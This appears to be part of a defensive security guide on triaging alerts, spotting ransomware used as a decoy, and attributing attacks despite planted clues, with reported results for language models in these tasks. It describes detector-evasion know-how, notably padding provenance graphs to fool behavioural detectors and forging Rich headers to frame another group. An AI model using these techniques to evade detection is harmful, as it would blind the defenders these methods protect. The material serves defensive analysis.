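Administrators run scripts, copy files between servers and log in remotely all day, and security tools flag some of this work. Suppose 2% of these alerts are malicious. An analyst who calls every alert routine is right 98% of the time but misses every attack. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a person or model handles these alerts.

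Defenders have to discount common activity, because otherwise they could not get through their alerts. In Canale's simulated company, simple detection rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. One of Canale's remedies gives less weight to rules that fire often:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here *s* is the signal's original score and *f* is the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 keeps a weight of about 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. This weighting makes the list of alerts usable and performed much better than the simple rules. But it reduces the weight of an intruder's signals as much as an administrator's if the intruder's actions set off only common rules.

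### What a change ticket is worth

How much a piece of evidence should change the 2% estimate depends on how much more often it appears in attacks than in honest work:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | honest work)

The starting odds that the task is malicious are 2 to 98. The first piece of evidence is the ticket number in the task's description, a field an attacker can write to. The number makes the task look more official, but if 60% of honest tasks and 60% of malicious ones cite a number, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 2%.

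The second piece of evidence comes from searching the change system, which is separate from the server. Suppose the search finds a matching ticket for 90% of honest work and 1% of attacks. Of 10,000 alerts, 200 are attacks and 9,800 are honest:

| Result of the search | Honest work | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket found | 8,820 | 2 | 0.02% |
| No ticket found | 980 | 198 | 16.8% |

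A team that closes every alert that has a matching ticket clears 88% of its alerts but misses 2 of the 200 attacks. The remaining alerts still include about five legitimate jobs for every attack, because administrators skip the paperwork in emergencies or forget it. A missing ticket is therefore a reason to keep investigating, but it isn't enough to conclude that an attack took place.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of attacks pass the search. More could pass if intruders control an account that can create tickets, or copy the number of a real ticket from somebody's email. If half of all attacks passed, finding a ticket would lower the estimate only to 1.1%, and finding none would raise it only to 9.3%. Investigators should therefore check who created the ticket and when, as well as what it covers.

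In the example case, the change system contains no ticket for the backup task, which raises the estimated probability of an attack from 2% to about 17%. That estimate ignores the ticket number cited in the task. Honest jobs without a ticket usually cite no number. Suppose 5% of them do, for example because somebody mistyped the number or took it from an older ticket system. Then 49 of the 980 honest jobs would cite a number with no matching ticket, compared with 119 of the 198 attacks, and the estimate would be about 71%. The 5% is invented, but the reasoning holds for any low figure. The ticket number was not evidence by itself, but it becomes strong evidence of an attack once a search fails to find the ticket. Before relying on this, investigators should try similar numbers and any older ticket system, and confirm that the search itself worked.

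### Six checks in order

The first check is whether the activity was approved, because this is quick to look up and does not depend on the compromised server. An intruder can prepare for every check to some degree, so each entry also describes what that preparation would require.

1. *Who approved it?* Investigators should ask the approver directly, by a route the intruder cannot read, such as a phone call. The approval record may show problems too. Canale's simulated attacks include approvals granted within seconds and emergency privileges used when there was no emergency. An intruder with the approver's account could prepare a convincing record, but not the approver's answer on the phone.

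2. *Which process started it?* The *parent process* is the one that launched another. CISA recommends learning which pairs are normal, since a word processor, for instance, seldom starts a command shell. This helps less with a scheduled task, because the Windows scheduler normally launches it no matter who created it. Investigators should find out which process and account created the task or last changed it. An intruder can give a Windows process a false parent, or create a task by writing directly to the registry, which leaves no standard event.

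3. *Do the signature and hash match?* A valid signature identifies a program's publisher and shows that nobody has changed the file since. A hash can expose a known tool under a false name, as when the group Storm-0501 disguised the file-transfer program Rclone as a Windows system process. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of Masquerading Across Platforms via Metadata and Execution Discrepancy* (2025) also suggests comparing a program's file name with the original name stored inside it. Intruders can falsify the stored name in their own programs. A genuine tool passes all these tests even when an intruder is using it.

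4. *How common is it on comparable machines?* If the company runs the same backup on 40 servers, the task should exist on all 40, with the same program and settings. Comparing names alone would miss a task that an intruder had altered, as APT41 did. A task found on one server may still be an administrator's temporary job. To make a malicious task look common, an intruder would need control of many machines or of the system that distributes software to them.

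5. *Does it fit the account's history?* For an administrator, the history should cover the usual tools, commands, working hours and machines. Automated accounts are easier to check because they should act at predictable times, between known machines. An intruder can copy these habits, as Volt Typhoon seems to have done. After several years of access, the intruder's own activity may also be part of the history. Investigators should therefore compare the activity with the account's documented purpose as well as its past.

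6. *What happened next?* A real backup should arrive at the company's storage, appear in the backup system's own records and contain files that somebody can restore. This is the hardest check to prepare for, because a thief has to send the data somewhere. An intruder can still rent storage from the cloud provider the company uses. CISA warns against trusting a provider's whole range of addresses for this reason, so investigators need to identify the storage account. A lack of later activity does not clear a suspicious job either, since Volt Typhoon often does little after obtaining passwords.

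Multiplying the results of these checks can overstate the probability of an attack, because the checks overlap. Suppose all attacks use an unsigned program, compared with 20% of honest jobs. An unsigned program would then seem five times as likely in an attack, which would raise the 17% estimate to 50%. But many honest jobs without tickets are scripts that an administrator wrote in a hurry, and people rarely sign these. If 60% of honest jobs without tickets are unsigned, the estimate rises only to 25%. A model that lists "no ticket, no signature, rare on other servers" as three separate warnings may be counting the same cause three times, because one hastily written script could explain them all.

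### Attacks shaped to resemble normal behaviour

Some detectors examine behaviour instead of names. Many of them use a *provenance graph*, a record of which process caused what. Each process, file or network connection is a point in the graph, and each recorded action is a link between two points. In the example case, the graph might link the scheduler to a program, and the program to the files it read and to an outgoing connection. The detector learns what normal graphs look like and flags the parts that differ.

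*Mimicry* means shaping an attack so that its behaviour looks normal. Living off the land achieves some of this without extra effort. Heinzl and Nissl point out that attacks with built-in tools produce graphs that closely resemble those of harmless administration. They also treat control over behaviour as separate from control over evidence. A tamper-evident log does not protect against mimicry, because it accurately records behaviour that is itself misleading.

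Intruders can also add harmless actions around the malicious ones. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues published attacks of this kind, and *ProvAgent* (2026) lists StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector among the detectors that proved highly vulnerable. According to *Marlin* (2024), the added actions can change the numerical summary that a detector computes for part of the graph. If the detector examines only a sample of the graph, they can also crowd the malicious actions out of that sample.

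Suppose a detector scores a program by the share of its actions that are unusual. A program with 5 unusual actions out of 10 scores 50%. If an intruder adds 990 ordinary actions, the score falls to 0.5%, although the program still performs the same five unusual actions. A detector that scores each action separately would still flag all five.

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) tested a detector called ProvFusion by adding 1,000 to 5,000 camouflage links to the malicious parts of a graph. ProvFusion's accuracy fell modestly, but the malicious behaviour remained visible. The researchers conclude that detectors that score individual points and links can withstand this kind of padding.

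ProvAgent learns what each kind of process normally does. If an attacker pads a backup program's activity with web browsing, the browsing may be harmless in itself, but it is unusual for a backup program and makes the detector more likely to flag it. ProvAgent's performance stayed stable when its designers applied Goyal and colleagues' published attack to one public dataset.

Both tests reused an existing attack instead of designing one against the new detector. In the code-review experiments, testing with fixed attacks made the danger look much smaller than it was, and the same could be true here. An intruder who understood ProvAgent could choose padding that suits the program, such as extra file copying for a backup tool. According to *Marlin*, mimicry is not always easy in a real attack, but a successful attempt almost guarantees complete evasion.

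Behavioural detection can also fail when attackers do not imitate normal activity. Canale ran general-purpose detection pipelines on 41 million provenance events from a public dataset, and they found almost nothing when limited to ten false alarms a day. Investigators should not treat the lack of an alert from a behavioural detector as evidence that a task is legitimate unless they know how often that detector catches real attacks on similar systems.

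### Models and routine administration

Canale's triage tests, which included nightly backups among the harmless activity, suggest how much weight a model's "benign" verdict deserves. At the error rates described earlier, that verdict would lower a 2% estimate to about 1% for flash-lite and 0.7% for Gemini 4. These figures are rough because Canale counted false alarms by alert and losses by attack. Even so, the verdict is much weaker evidence than a matching ticket, which lowers the estimate to 0.02% under the assumptions above.

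Other agents may do better. At the rates measured for the cloud agent in SIR-Bench, a dismissal would lower the estimate to about 0.08%. That benchmark did not use attacks tailored to the model, and cover stories could make the result worse. A team should measure both rates on its own past cases before deciding how much to trust a "benign" verdict.

For the backup task, ordinary code should look up the ticket, compare the task with those on similar servers and retrieve the backup system's records for the night. The model can then suggest innocent explanations that fit all the results and name the person who could confirm each one. If only the ticket search is complete, the model could report that a scheduled task with a backup-like name cites a change ticket that isn't in the change system, and that the task's purpose is unknown.

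## Working out whether ransomware or disruption hides another aim

The ransom note that appeared at 07:30 in the example case makes it easy to explain the whole night as a break-in by criminals who want money. An intruder can use a conspicuous event like this to mislead investigators about the incident. Some intruders disguise destruction as extortion. Others encrypt machines to make evidence of spying unreadable, or flood a website with traffic to keep responders busy.

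*Ransomware* encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment for the key. Many groups practise *double extortion*, in which they copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it. Most ransom notes come from people who want money, so investigators need specific findings before concluding that the attackers have another aim.

### Destruction presented as extortion

NotPetya began spreading around the world on 27 June 2017. It displayed a ransom demand and shared much of its code with Petya, a ransomware family from 2016, so at first it looked like a new version of Petya. Analysts changed their minds when they examined the "personal installation key" that victims had to send with their payment.

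In earlier versions of Petya, this string made recovery possible:

1. The malware generated a random key and used it to encrypt the disk's file index.
2. It encrypted that key with the operators' public key and showed the result to the victim as an ID.
3. It erased the original key from the disk.
4. A victim who paid sent the ID to the operators, who used their private key to recover the disk key.

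NotPetya also erased the disk key. But Malwarebytes' *EternalPetya and the lost Salsa20 key* (2017) showed that the malware generated the victim ID at random before creating the key. The ID therefore contained nothing the operators could decrypt. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reports the same result.

A random ID could still work if the malware sent both the ID and the key to its operators, who could then look up the key. A reader made this objection in a comment on Kaspersky's post. So investigators who repeat the test on other malware should check whether a copy of the key left the machine.

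Other evidence pointed to destruction. In *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, Suiche (2017) found that NotPetya overwrote 18 disk sectors without saving them, whereas the 2016 version of Petya kept a recoverable copy. Most machines store nothing important in those sectors, which weakens this evidence. NotPetya also deliberately wiped the first ten sectors if it found Kaspersky's antivirus program running or failed to install its own startup code. The payment email address had stopped working too, but this can also happen to real extortionists.

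MITRE's *NotPetya* (2019) links the attack to Sandworm, a Russian state group, and says the attackers never meant the data to be recoverable. CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* nevertheless describes a method for decrypting the complete disk without the attackers' help. Whether the attackers can supply a key is therefore a separate question from whether the data are lost, and only the first bears on their motive.

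WhisperGate appeared in Ukraine on 13 January 2022 with a note demanding $10,000 in bitcoin. Microsoft found that it overwrote the *boot record*, the part of a disk that a computer uses to start, and provided no way to restore it. A second program replaced the contents of files with a repeated byte, so no decryption key could recover them.

Microsoft also listed ways the note differed from criminal groups' notes. It stated a fixed price and a payment address, which criminal notes rarely did by then. The only contact it gave was an account on an encrypted messaging service. It had no victim ID, so the operators could not have matched a payment to a key. Several victims also received the same malware unchanged. These differences support the finding, but an imitator could easily correct most of them. The lack of any means of recovery is stronger evidence. Overwriting the boot record would not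 have been enough evidence on its own, since the original Petya also did that and could undo it.

### A decoy beside the destructive program

Six weeks later, intruders used a different arrangement in Ukraine. On 23 February 2022, hours before Russia's invasion, a destructive program called HermeticWiper hit hundreds of machines in at least five organisations. On some machines, the attackers also installed HermeticRansom, which encrypted files and left a ransom note. ESET (2022) recorded this order on one machine:

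| Time (UTC) | Program installed |
|---|---|
| 17:49:55 | HermeticWiper |
| 18:06:57 | HermeticRansom |
| 18:26:07 | A second copy of HermeticWiper |

An investigator who found only the ransom note could have reported extortion. The wiper on the same machine contradicts that account, since an extortionist has little reason to destroy the files before and after encrypting them. ESET suggested the ransomware may have been meant to hide the wiper, and the security company Symantec also thought it was probably a decoy, according to Security Affairs.

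HermeticWiper destroyed evidence as well as data. It overwrote its own file, the Windows event logs, the file index and the file-system log, which investigators would use to reconstruct the attack. The times in the table come from ESET's monitoring, so they do not depend on what survived on the disk.

CrowdStrike's *Decryptable PartyTicket Ransomware Reportedly Targeting Ukrainian Entities* explains that a coding error made HermeticRansom, which it calls PartyTicket, generate the same key every time it ran. This let CrowdStrike publish a script that recovers the files. Because a mistake can make files recoverable, recoverable files do not prove that extortion was genuine. CrowdStrike took the poor workmanship as a sign that the developers were inexperienced or short of time.

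Earlier that day, *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a service with traffic until it stops responding, had hit major Ukrainian websites. They could have occupied responders while the attackers prepared the wiper, but ESET's timeline shows only the order of events. Criminals also use such attacks to pressure victims who refuse to pay. Investigators looking for a diversion should check what happened elsewhere during the flood, especially new logins, changes to permissions and large outgoing transfers. Someone not working to restore the website should do this, because a diversion succeeds if everyone is busy with the visible problem.

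### Spies who pose as extortionists

In *ChamelGang & Friends*, Milenkoski and Vögele list what an espionage group can gain from ransomware: money, disruption, distraction, misattribution and the removal of evidence. They suspect that ChamelGang, a group they link to China, attacked the Presidency of Brazil and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a major hospital, in 2022. Both attacks were publicly known only as ransomware incidents.

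The researchers changed their interpretation because the code, certificates and other details of the ransomware, called CatB, overlapped with those of custom malware from ChamelGang's earlier spying. This ties the ransomware to an espionage group but does not show which of the five benefits the group wanted. Whether an attack is labeled ransomware or spying still matters, because police usually handle ransomware while intelligence agencies handle spying. If the two do not share information, a government may restore its computers without learning what a foreign state took.

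In early 2026, an impostor messaged employees at one organisation on Microsoft Teams and persuaded them to share their screens and type their passwords into text files. The impostor later copied data and emailed staff to demand a ransom. An entry on the website of Chaos, a criminal ransomware group, seemed to confirm that the group was responsible.

Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) attributes the intrusion, with moderate confidence, to MuddyWater, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry. Three findings changed the initial account:

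- The intruder encrypted nothing, although Chaos normally encrypts its victims' files.
- The emails told staff to look for a note on their desktops, but a search of every machine found none.
- The malware carried a code-signing certificate that researchers had already linked to MuddyWater, and it contacted a server linked to the same group.

The intruder published the stolen data, and the victim confirmed that it was genuine. Real extortionists do this too, and some skip encryption because the threat of publication is enough. Chaos also impersonates IT staff and uses legitimate remote-access tools. The case for a hidden aim therefore depends heavily on the certificate and the server. If Rapid7 is wrong about who was responsible, it also loses much of its evidence about motive.

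The intruder had also installed two remote-access tools, DWAgent and AnyDesk. Rapid7 points out that a ransom negotiation could distract defenders from finding such tools. A team that negotiates, resets a few passwords and closes the case could leave the intruder with working access.

### Suspicions that proved weak

Investigators can also see a hidden aim where there is none. In March 2019, the LockerGoga ransomware forced the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro to run some plants manually. The version used there changed passwords, disabled network connections and forced machines to restart. These steps made it harder for the company to pay, which is odd for an attack meant to make money. The attack also came the day after the company announced a new chief executive.

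In Dragos' *Spyware Stealer Locker Wiper*, Joe Slowik argued that the Norsk Hydro attack might have been sabotage disguised as crime, but acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient. In CyberScoop's *Why the Norsk Hydro attack is a ‘blueprint’ for disruptive hacking operations*, Recorded Future analyst Allan Liska gave a simpler explanation, that criminals may have wanted to cause enough damage to force a payment and gone too far.

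Later evidence favours Liska's explanation. In September 2025, US prosecutors charged a Ukrainian man, Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, with running LockerGoga and two other kinds of ransomware for profit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ransomware Administrator Charged with Cybercrimes for Deploying “Lockergoga,” “Nefilim,” and “Megacortex” Ransomware*, victims who paid received a decryption tool. The Norwegian police (Politiet, 2025) have charged the same man over the Hydro attack and describe a strictly organised criminal network with a large money-handling operation. No court has tested these allegations, but they leave little support for the theory of state sabotage.

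Symantec rejected a similar suspicion, that ransomware was a cover for spying, in a case from late 2024. An intruder encrypted machines at a software company in South Asia with ransomware called RA World and demanded $2 million, or $1 million if the company paid within three days. The suspicion was natural because the intruder had used a private set of tools that had previously appeared only in Chinese espionage, mostly against government ministries.

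Symantec's *China-linked Espionage Tools Used in Ransomware Attacks* gives three reasons to doubt that the ransomware was a cover for espionage. The ransomware hid the espionage tools poorly. The company had little strategic value compared with the earlier targets. And the attacker spent time corresponding with the victim about the ransom, apparently in earnest. Symantec thinks the most likely explanation is that someone, possibly a single person, was using an employer's tools to earn money on the side. The tools were evidence of a likely connection to espionage, but not of why someone had used them in this attack.

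The motive for an attack on a financial institution in Asia in May 2025 remains unclear. The intruders spent about two weeks in the network before deploying the Fog ransomware. They had installed employee-monitoring software that can record screens and keystrokes, and several days after the encryption they set up a service to keep their access. Symantec's *Fog Ransomware* calls both steps unusual for a ransomware attack. It suggests the ransomware may have been a decoy, or that the intruders wanted both information and money.

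### Which findings bear on motive

The most useful test is whether the attacker could restore the data. Investigators should check on a copy of the disk whether the malware preserved the original contents, whether it kept or sent a usable key, and whether the victim's ID leads to that key. If the malware's design makes recovery impossible, extortion is much less likely to be the aim, though a programming error could also be the cause. If recovery works, the result is less informative, because a disguised attack can also use working ransomware.

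Investigators can test whether a ransom demand is real without paying it. A negotiator can ask the attacker to decrypt a harmless file and prove possession of the stolen data. An attacker who can do neither may be bluffing or may never have intended to negotiate. But the supposed Chaos attacker gave staff a way to negotiate and published genuine data, so a convincing exchange does not rule out another aim.

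If investigators can identify the files the intruder copied, they can help show whether the aim was spying. One diplomat's mailbox or the designs for one product would suit a spy better than a broad collection of payroll and customer records. But criminals often take whatever they can find, and a spy can copy worthless files too, to disguise which ones mattered.

It is easy to misjudge how long attackers were in a network and what that implies. ESET inferred that the Hermetic attackers had prepared well in advance, partly from a code-signing certificate issued in April 2021, ten months before the attack. That date came from an independent company, but it shows when the attackers obtained the certificate, not when they entered any victim's network. Their use of a central management server to distribute the wiper was better evidence of earlier access. Even if attackers did spend several weeks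 in a network, that is consistent with ordinary crime, because extortionists need time to explore and find valuable data. Activity after the ransom demand is more informative, since most extortionists have little left to do on the machines by then.

The choice of victim matters most when investigators can compare several, because one wealthy victim is consistent with almost any motive. The WhisperGate victims that Microsoft identified were all in Ukraine and included government bodies, charities and technology companies. Tymoshchuk, by contrast, allegedly looked up companies' net worth and preferred those in the US, Canada or Australia with annual revenue above $100 million.

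Victims may also have reasons to prefer one explanation of an attack. Dragos notes that insurers refused NotPetya claims from the drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez because they considered the attack an act of war. A company that fears the same outcome may share little evidence of state involvement. Someone judging the investigation should ask who called the attack "ransomware" and what they stood to gain from that label.

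### The 41 GB and the ransom note

In the example case, the transfer of 41 GB ended at 02:50, and the ransom note appeared 4 hours and 40 minutes later. Because the data left before the ransom demand, a model could easily present it as a discovery that theft was the real aim and the note was a cover.

Double extortion would also put copying before encryption, because the intruder has to copy the data before threatening to publish it and then needs time to prepare the encryption. The delay does not show whether the intruder is a criminal or a spy either, since both might want to finish the transfer before anyone notices.

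Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 incidents with a ransom note hide another aim and the other 900 are ordinary extortion. Suppose also that a large transfer comes before the note in 95% of the disguised incidents and 90% of the ordinary ones. The transfer would then appear in 95 disguised incidents and 810 ordinary ones, so seeing it would raise the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to only about 10.5%.

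Now suppose investigators find that the intruder installed a remote-access tool after leaving the ransom note, as in the Fog attack. If this happens in half of disguised incidents and a tenth of ordinary ones, whether or not the transfer occurred, the probability that the incident is disguised rises to about 37%. These rates are all invented, but they show that a finding can be suspicious and well worth pursuing even when ordinary extortion remains the more likely explanation.

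The investigators have a note, but they have not yet established that the intruder encrypted anything. They should fill in the rest before choosing an account:

| What to check | Would fit ordinary extortion | Would make another aim more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Whether files are encrypted, and whether the attacker can restore one | The attacker restores a sample | The malware destroyed the contents or kept no usable key |
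| Whether the contact in the note replies | The attacker proves possession of the data and negotiates | Nobody replies, or the instructions lead nowhere |
| Which files make up the 41 GB | A broad collection of business records | A narrow set with little resale or blackmail value |
| When the stolen account was first misused, and what happened after 07:30 | Some days of preparation, then no further activity | Months of quiet access, or new tools after the note |
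| Who else received the same note | Companies able to pay | Organisations with a political or strategic connection |

The server's log may not answer the third question, because the intruder probably collected the files during the two-hour gap. Investigators can look for leftover archives on the server, check the storage systems the files came from, and ask the attacker for a list of the stolen files. The attacker's list could be false, so investigators should compare it with the size of the transfer and the storage systems' records.

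The team should start some work before it knows the attacker's motive. It should copy the server's disk before restoring it, since restoring it can overwrite the evidence of an earlier intrusion. It should also look for remote-access tools on every machine the stolen account reached. This takes some time, but it may be the only way to remove the intruder if the ransom note is a cover.

### When the first summary settles the case

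Investigations usually get a title within minutes. If someone titles one "ransomware attack on file server", a model will probably plan its searches around that title. It will look for encrypted files, identify the ransomware family and check the backups. Each result will add detail to the explanation that the attacker wanted money, but none of these searches would reveal a remote-access tool on another machine.

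The problem is worse in agents that plan from summaries of earlier output, like the one described in the first section. If the first summary reads "data stolen for double extortion", the model in the next round receives a motive listed among the facts, with no sign that it was a guess from an earlier step.

News coverage of the RA World case contains the same kind of error. Symantec considered the theory that the ransomware was a decoy and found it unlikely, but TechRadar's *China government-linked hackers caught running a seriously dangerous ransomware scam* presents it as Symantec's own suspicion. A model that read only the article would start from an explanation that Symantec doubted, and would have no reason to look for the attacker's correspondence with the victim.

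A model can also stop investigating too early, as the one in ALERT-BENCH often did after searches that returned nothing. Asking it to review its own work did more harm than good. Those results concern single alerts, so they do not show how strongly a ransomware label influences a longer investigation. They do suggest that adding "consider other explanations" to the prompt is a weak safeguard.

A better approach is to control what each step receives. The first summary should report observations without suggesting a motive: "41 GB left the network between 01:55 and 02:50. A ransom note appeared at 07:30. Encryption has not yet been checked, and the motive is unknown." The title should also be neutral, such as "unauthorised access to file server, 3 June".

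The agent should then keep a list of rival explanations outside its running summary. In this case, the list would include ordinary double extortion, theft with the ransom note as a cover, destruction presented as extortion, and an intruder who wanted both information and money. For each explanation, the model writes down what else should be true if it is correct and what would count against it. An ordinary program stores the list and returns it in full at every round, so the model cannot lose an explanation by leaving it out of a summary. To remove one, the model must cite a record that contradicts it.

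The list of explanations also helps the model choose its searches. Another search for stolen data would do little to distinguish the four explanations, because three of them predict that it will find some. Checking for new remote-access tools after 07:30 is more useful because the explanations predict different results. The investigation should end only when the agent has completed the checks that distinguish the explanations or reported why it could not.

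A second model run can examine the login, the program, the task and the transfer, and record what they suggest, before the team gives it the ransom note. The team should store that answer where later steps cannot overturn it, because later steps overturned earlier answers in the debating code-review system.

A team can measure how a label affects its own agent by running the same closed cases several times with a neutral title and several times with "ransomware" in the title, leaving the evidence unchanged. If the agent opens fewer unrelated records or infers a different motive under the ransomware title, the label is influencing decisions that should rest on the evidence. The cases should include both real extortion and disguised attacks, because an agent that suspects a foreign state in every ransomware case would also be wrong most of the time.

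## Judging who was responsible when clues may be planted

The program in the example case contains text strings typical of a known group, group A. Group A may have written the program, or somebody else may have copied the strings from A's earlier malware so that investigators would blame A. *Attribution*, establishing who carried out an attack, often depends on clues that are this easy to copy.

### What each clue costs to imitate

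Analysts compare an intrusion with earlier ones and look for a group whose past work it resembles. The group's name is usually a label that a security company gave to a set of similar intrusions. Linking that label to a country or an agency takes further evidence, and analysts rarely identify a person directly.

| Clue | What analysts compare | What an imitator needs | What may expose the imitation |
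|---|---|---|---|
| Strings and build details | Names, messages and compiler data left in a program | One published sample and a little editing | Build details that do not fit the code |
| Code | Functions shared with earlier malware | A copy of the malware and the skill to reuse it | Borrowed parts that serve no purpose |
| Language | Words, spelling and system settings | A translation tool | Mistakes a native speaker would not make |
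| Working hours | Times of commands, compared with time zones and holidays | Patience, or a scheduler | Lapses during a long operation |
| Methods | The choice and order of techniques | A public report about the group | Missing habits that no report describes |
| Infrastructure | Servers, domains, and registration and payment details | An account with the same hosting company, or control of the group's own servers | The provider's login and payment records |

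These estimates of how hard each clue is to fake are rough, and faking gets easier when a group's source code leaks or a company publishes a detailed report. A clue can also have several explanations even if nobody planted it. In the example case, all the activity took place between 00:52 and 07:30. Those are office hours in another part of the world, but they are also when an intruder anywhere would expect the fewest staff to be watching.

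### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware called Olympic Destroyer shut down display screens and Wi-Fi. It also took down the Games' website, so visitors could not print their tickets, and stopped the ski gates and lifts at a nearby resort. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, the malware collected passwords, used them to spread through the network, and overwrote files on shared drives for an hour. It then cleared the event logs and restarted each machine.

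Within weeks, people had suggested several culprits. Researchers at Cisco noticed techniques that resembled NotPetya's. Intezer reported links to Chinese groups. The Washington Post cited unnamed US officials who blamed Russian military spies. Recorded Future found small amounts of code shared with many unrelated groups, blamed none of them, and warned that somebody might have mixed the code to confuse researchers.

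Kaspersky found what looked like much stronger evidence against Lazarus, the group linked to North Korea. The part of the malware that destroyed files worked almost exactly like a Lazarus program, overwriting files with zeros in 4,096-byte blocks. This similarity was only a weak link, but the two programs also had identical *Rich headers*. A Rich header is an undocumented block of data that Microsoft's development software writes near the start of a program, listing the tools that built it, their versions, and how many components each tool produced. Kaspersky's similarity search found a 100% match with Lazarus malware and no match with any other known file.

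Some of the researchers doubted that Lazarus was responsible. North Korea had little reason to disrupt a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. The malware also differed from Lazarus's earlier work. Lazarus had protected some of its programs with passwords of 30 or more characters, which it never stored in the malware. Olympic Destroyer used the same technique with the password "123", which gave no protection because it was stored in the program itself.

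The researchers therefore compared the header with the program itself, as a second article on Securelist explains:

1. The header described a small program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from 1998. That description fitted the Lazarus program perfectly.
2. The Olympic Destroyer program referred to a Windows library that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.
3. Its startup code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
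4. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with Visual Studio 2010, it had a completely different header.

Kaspersky concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus program. Another version of the malware supported this conclusion. It was compiled nearly two hours after the attack began, according to its timestamp, and no longer waited an hour before shutting machines down. Its header appeared genuine, and Kaspersky suggested that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to fake it. Compile times can be false, but the mismatch between the first version's header and its code is evidence of copying even if the timestamp is wrong.

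The forged header showed that somebody wanted to implicate Lazarus, but not who. Kaspersky traced a control server in Argentina to a buyer who had connected through a commercial privacy service in Norway. It also traced a related email address to a small network in Kazakhstan, but could get no further. The intruders had used hosting and privacy services previously used by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also called APT28 or Fancy Bear. Kaspersky pointed out that somebody might be framing Sofacy too, and left the question open. Talos, Cisco's research group, also found the evidence contradictory and questioned attribution based on software alone.

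In October 2020, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Researchers call this unit Sandworm. The UK government put the probability that the unit was responsible at 95% or more, and said it had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. On the same day, US prosecutors announced charges against six of the unit's officers. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer, and stresses that the charges are only accusations. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment also alleges that the conspirators wrote the code to look like Lazarus's.

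Sofacy belongs to a different GRU unit, so the hosting and privacy services had pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit. The UK statement contains little technical evidence, so outsiders must take its conclusion partly on trust. But SecureWorld quotes John Demers, the US official who announced the charges, as saying that cybersecurity researchers had also traced the attack to Sandworm.

If a language model had received only the result of Kaspersky's similarity search, it would have seen a perfect match with Lazarus and no sign of a problem. The search worked correctly, since the headers were identical. Before a model sees such a match, ordinary code should test whether the matching feature is consistent with the rest of the file, then give the model both results together.

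### A false name, false words and real servers

In April 2015, intruders took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. A group calling itself the CyberCaliphate, which posed as supporters of Islamic State, claimed responsibility through the station's hijacked social media accounts. The security company FireEye later linked the group's website to infrastructure that APT28 had used, and in 2025 the French government publicly blamed APT28. A persona like this takes little effort to create, because it needs only a name, a logo and some slogans.

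Lazarus has also planted false clues. Trend Micro found Russian commands written in Latin letters in malware the group used in a series of attacks on banks. According to The Washington Times (2017), researchers at BAE Systems concluded that the malware's author was not a native Russian speaker and had added the words to confuse investigators. Language models can now write fluent Russian, so investigators can no longer count on language mistakes to reveal a planted clue.

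In October 2019, the NCSC and the NSA reported that Turla, a group linked to Russia, had obtained hacking tools from an Iranian group and gained access to servers the Iranian group used to control its victims' machines. Turla then used that access to install its own malware. An investigator who traced an attack to one of these servers could correctly show that Iranian hackers had set it up, yet be wrong about who was using it. Even when a clue is genuine, the investigator still needs evidence of who controlled the server at the time of the attack, such as the server's login records or malware found only in Turla's operations.

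### How well models name the attacker

*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that names the group behind an attack. The system takes a list of techniques, malware, tools, network addresses and dates, and searches 2,199 older threat reports for similar passages. One model checks whether the passages are relevant, and another chooses the most likely groups and explains its choice. The test used 30 reports from after the models' training cut-off, with web search off, so the models could not recall or look up the answer.

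With GPT-4o, the system's first choice was the right group in 63% of the 30 reports, and one of its first two choices was right in 73%. Its first choice of country was right in 87%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure is about 46% to 78%. The scoring was also generous, because it counted an answer as correct if any of three attempts produced it, while an investigator who got three different answers wouldn't know which to keep.

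The test was also easier than a real investigation because GPT-4o had extracted the evidence from finished reports, whose writers had already decided what mattered. In one case, the input included the name of Crimson RAT, a program closely associated with the group the system correctly identified. Rani and Shukla do not describe any planted clues. If a false flag had fooled a report's writer, the system would presumably have scored a point for making the same mistake.

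One of the system's errors shows how an easily faked clue could mislead it. It attributed a Lazarus operation to Kimsuky, another North Korean group, largely because the targets were South Korean and the attackers had used domains resembling those of a South Korean email provider. Anybody can register such domains. The explanation was still fluent. GPT-4o gave the system's explanations an average of 8.9 out of 10 for fluency, but that score doesn't help a reader tell a right attribution from a wrong one.

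Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested false-flag detection directly by giving 15 models about 900 items and asking whether a clue was intentionally misleading. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of false flags a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5 scored highest at 0.679, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.501, and the weakest model, a small one specialised in security, scored 0.286.

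These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the items were false flags. If half of them were, a model that answered "yes" every time would score 0.667, almost the same as GPT-5. The task description includes one example, planted strings that imitate another group's tools, but not the number of items that came from real operations. The results are a reason for caution, but they can't be used to predict how a model would handle another attack like Olympic Destroyer.

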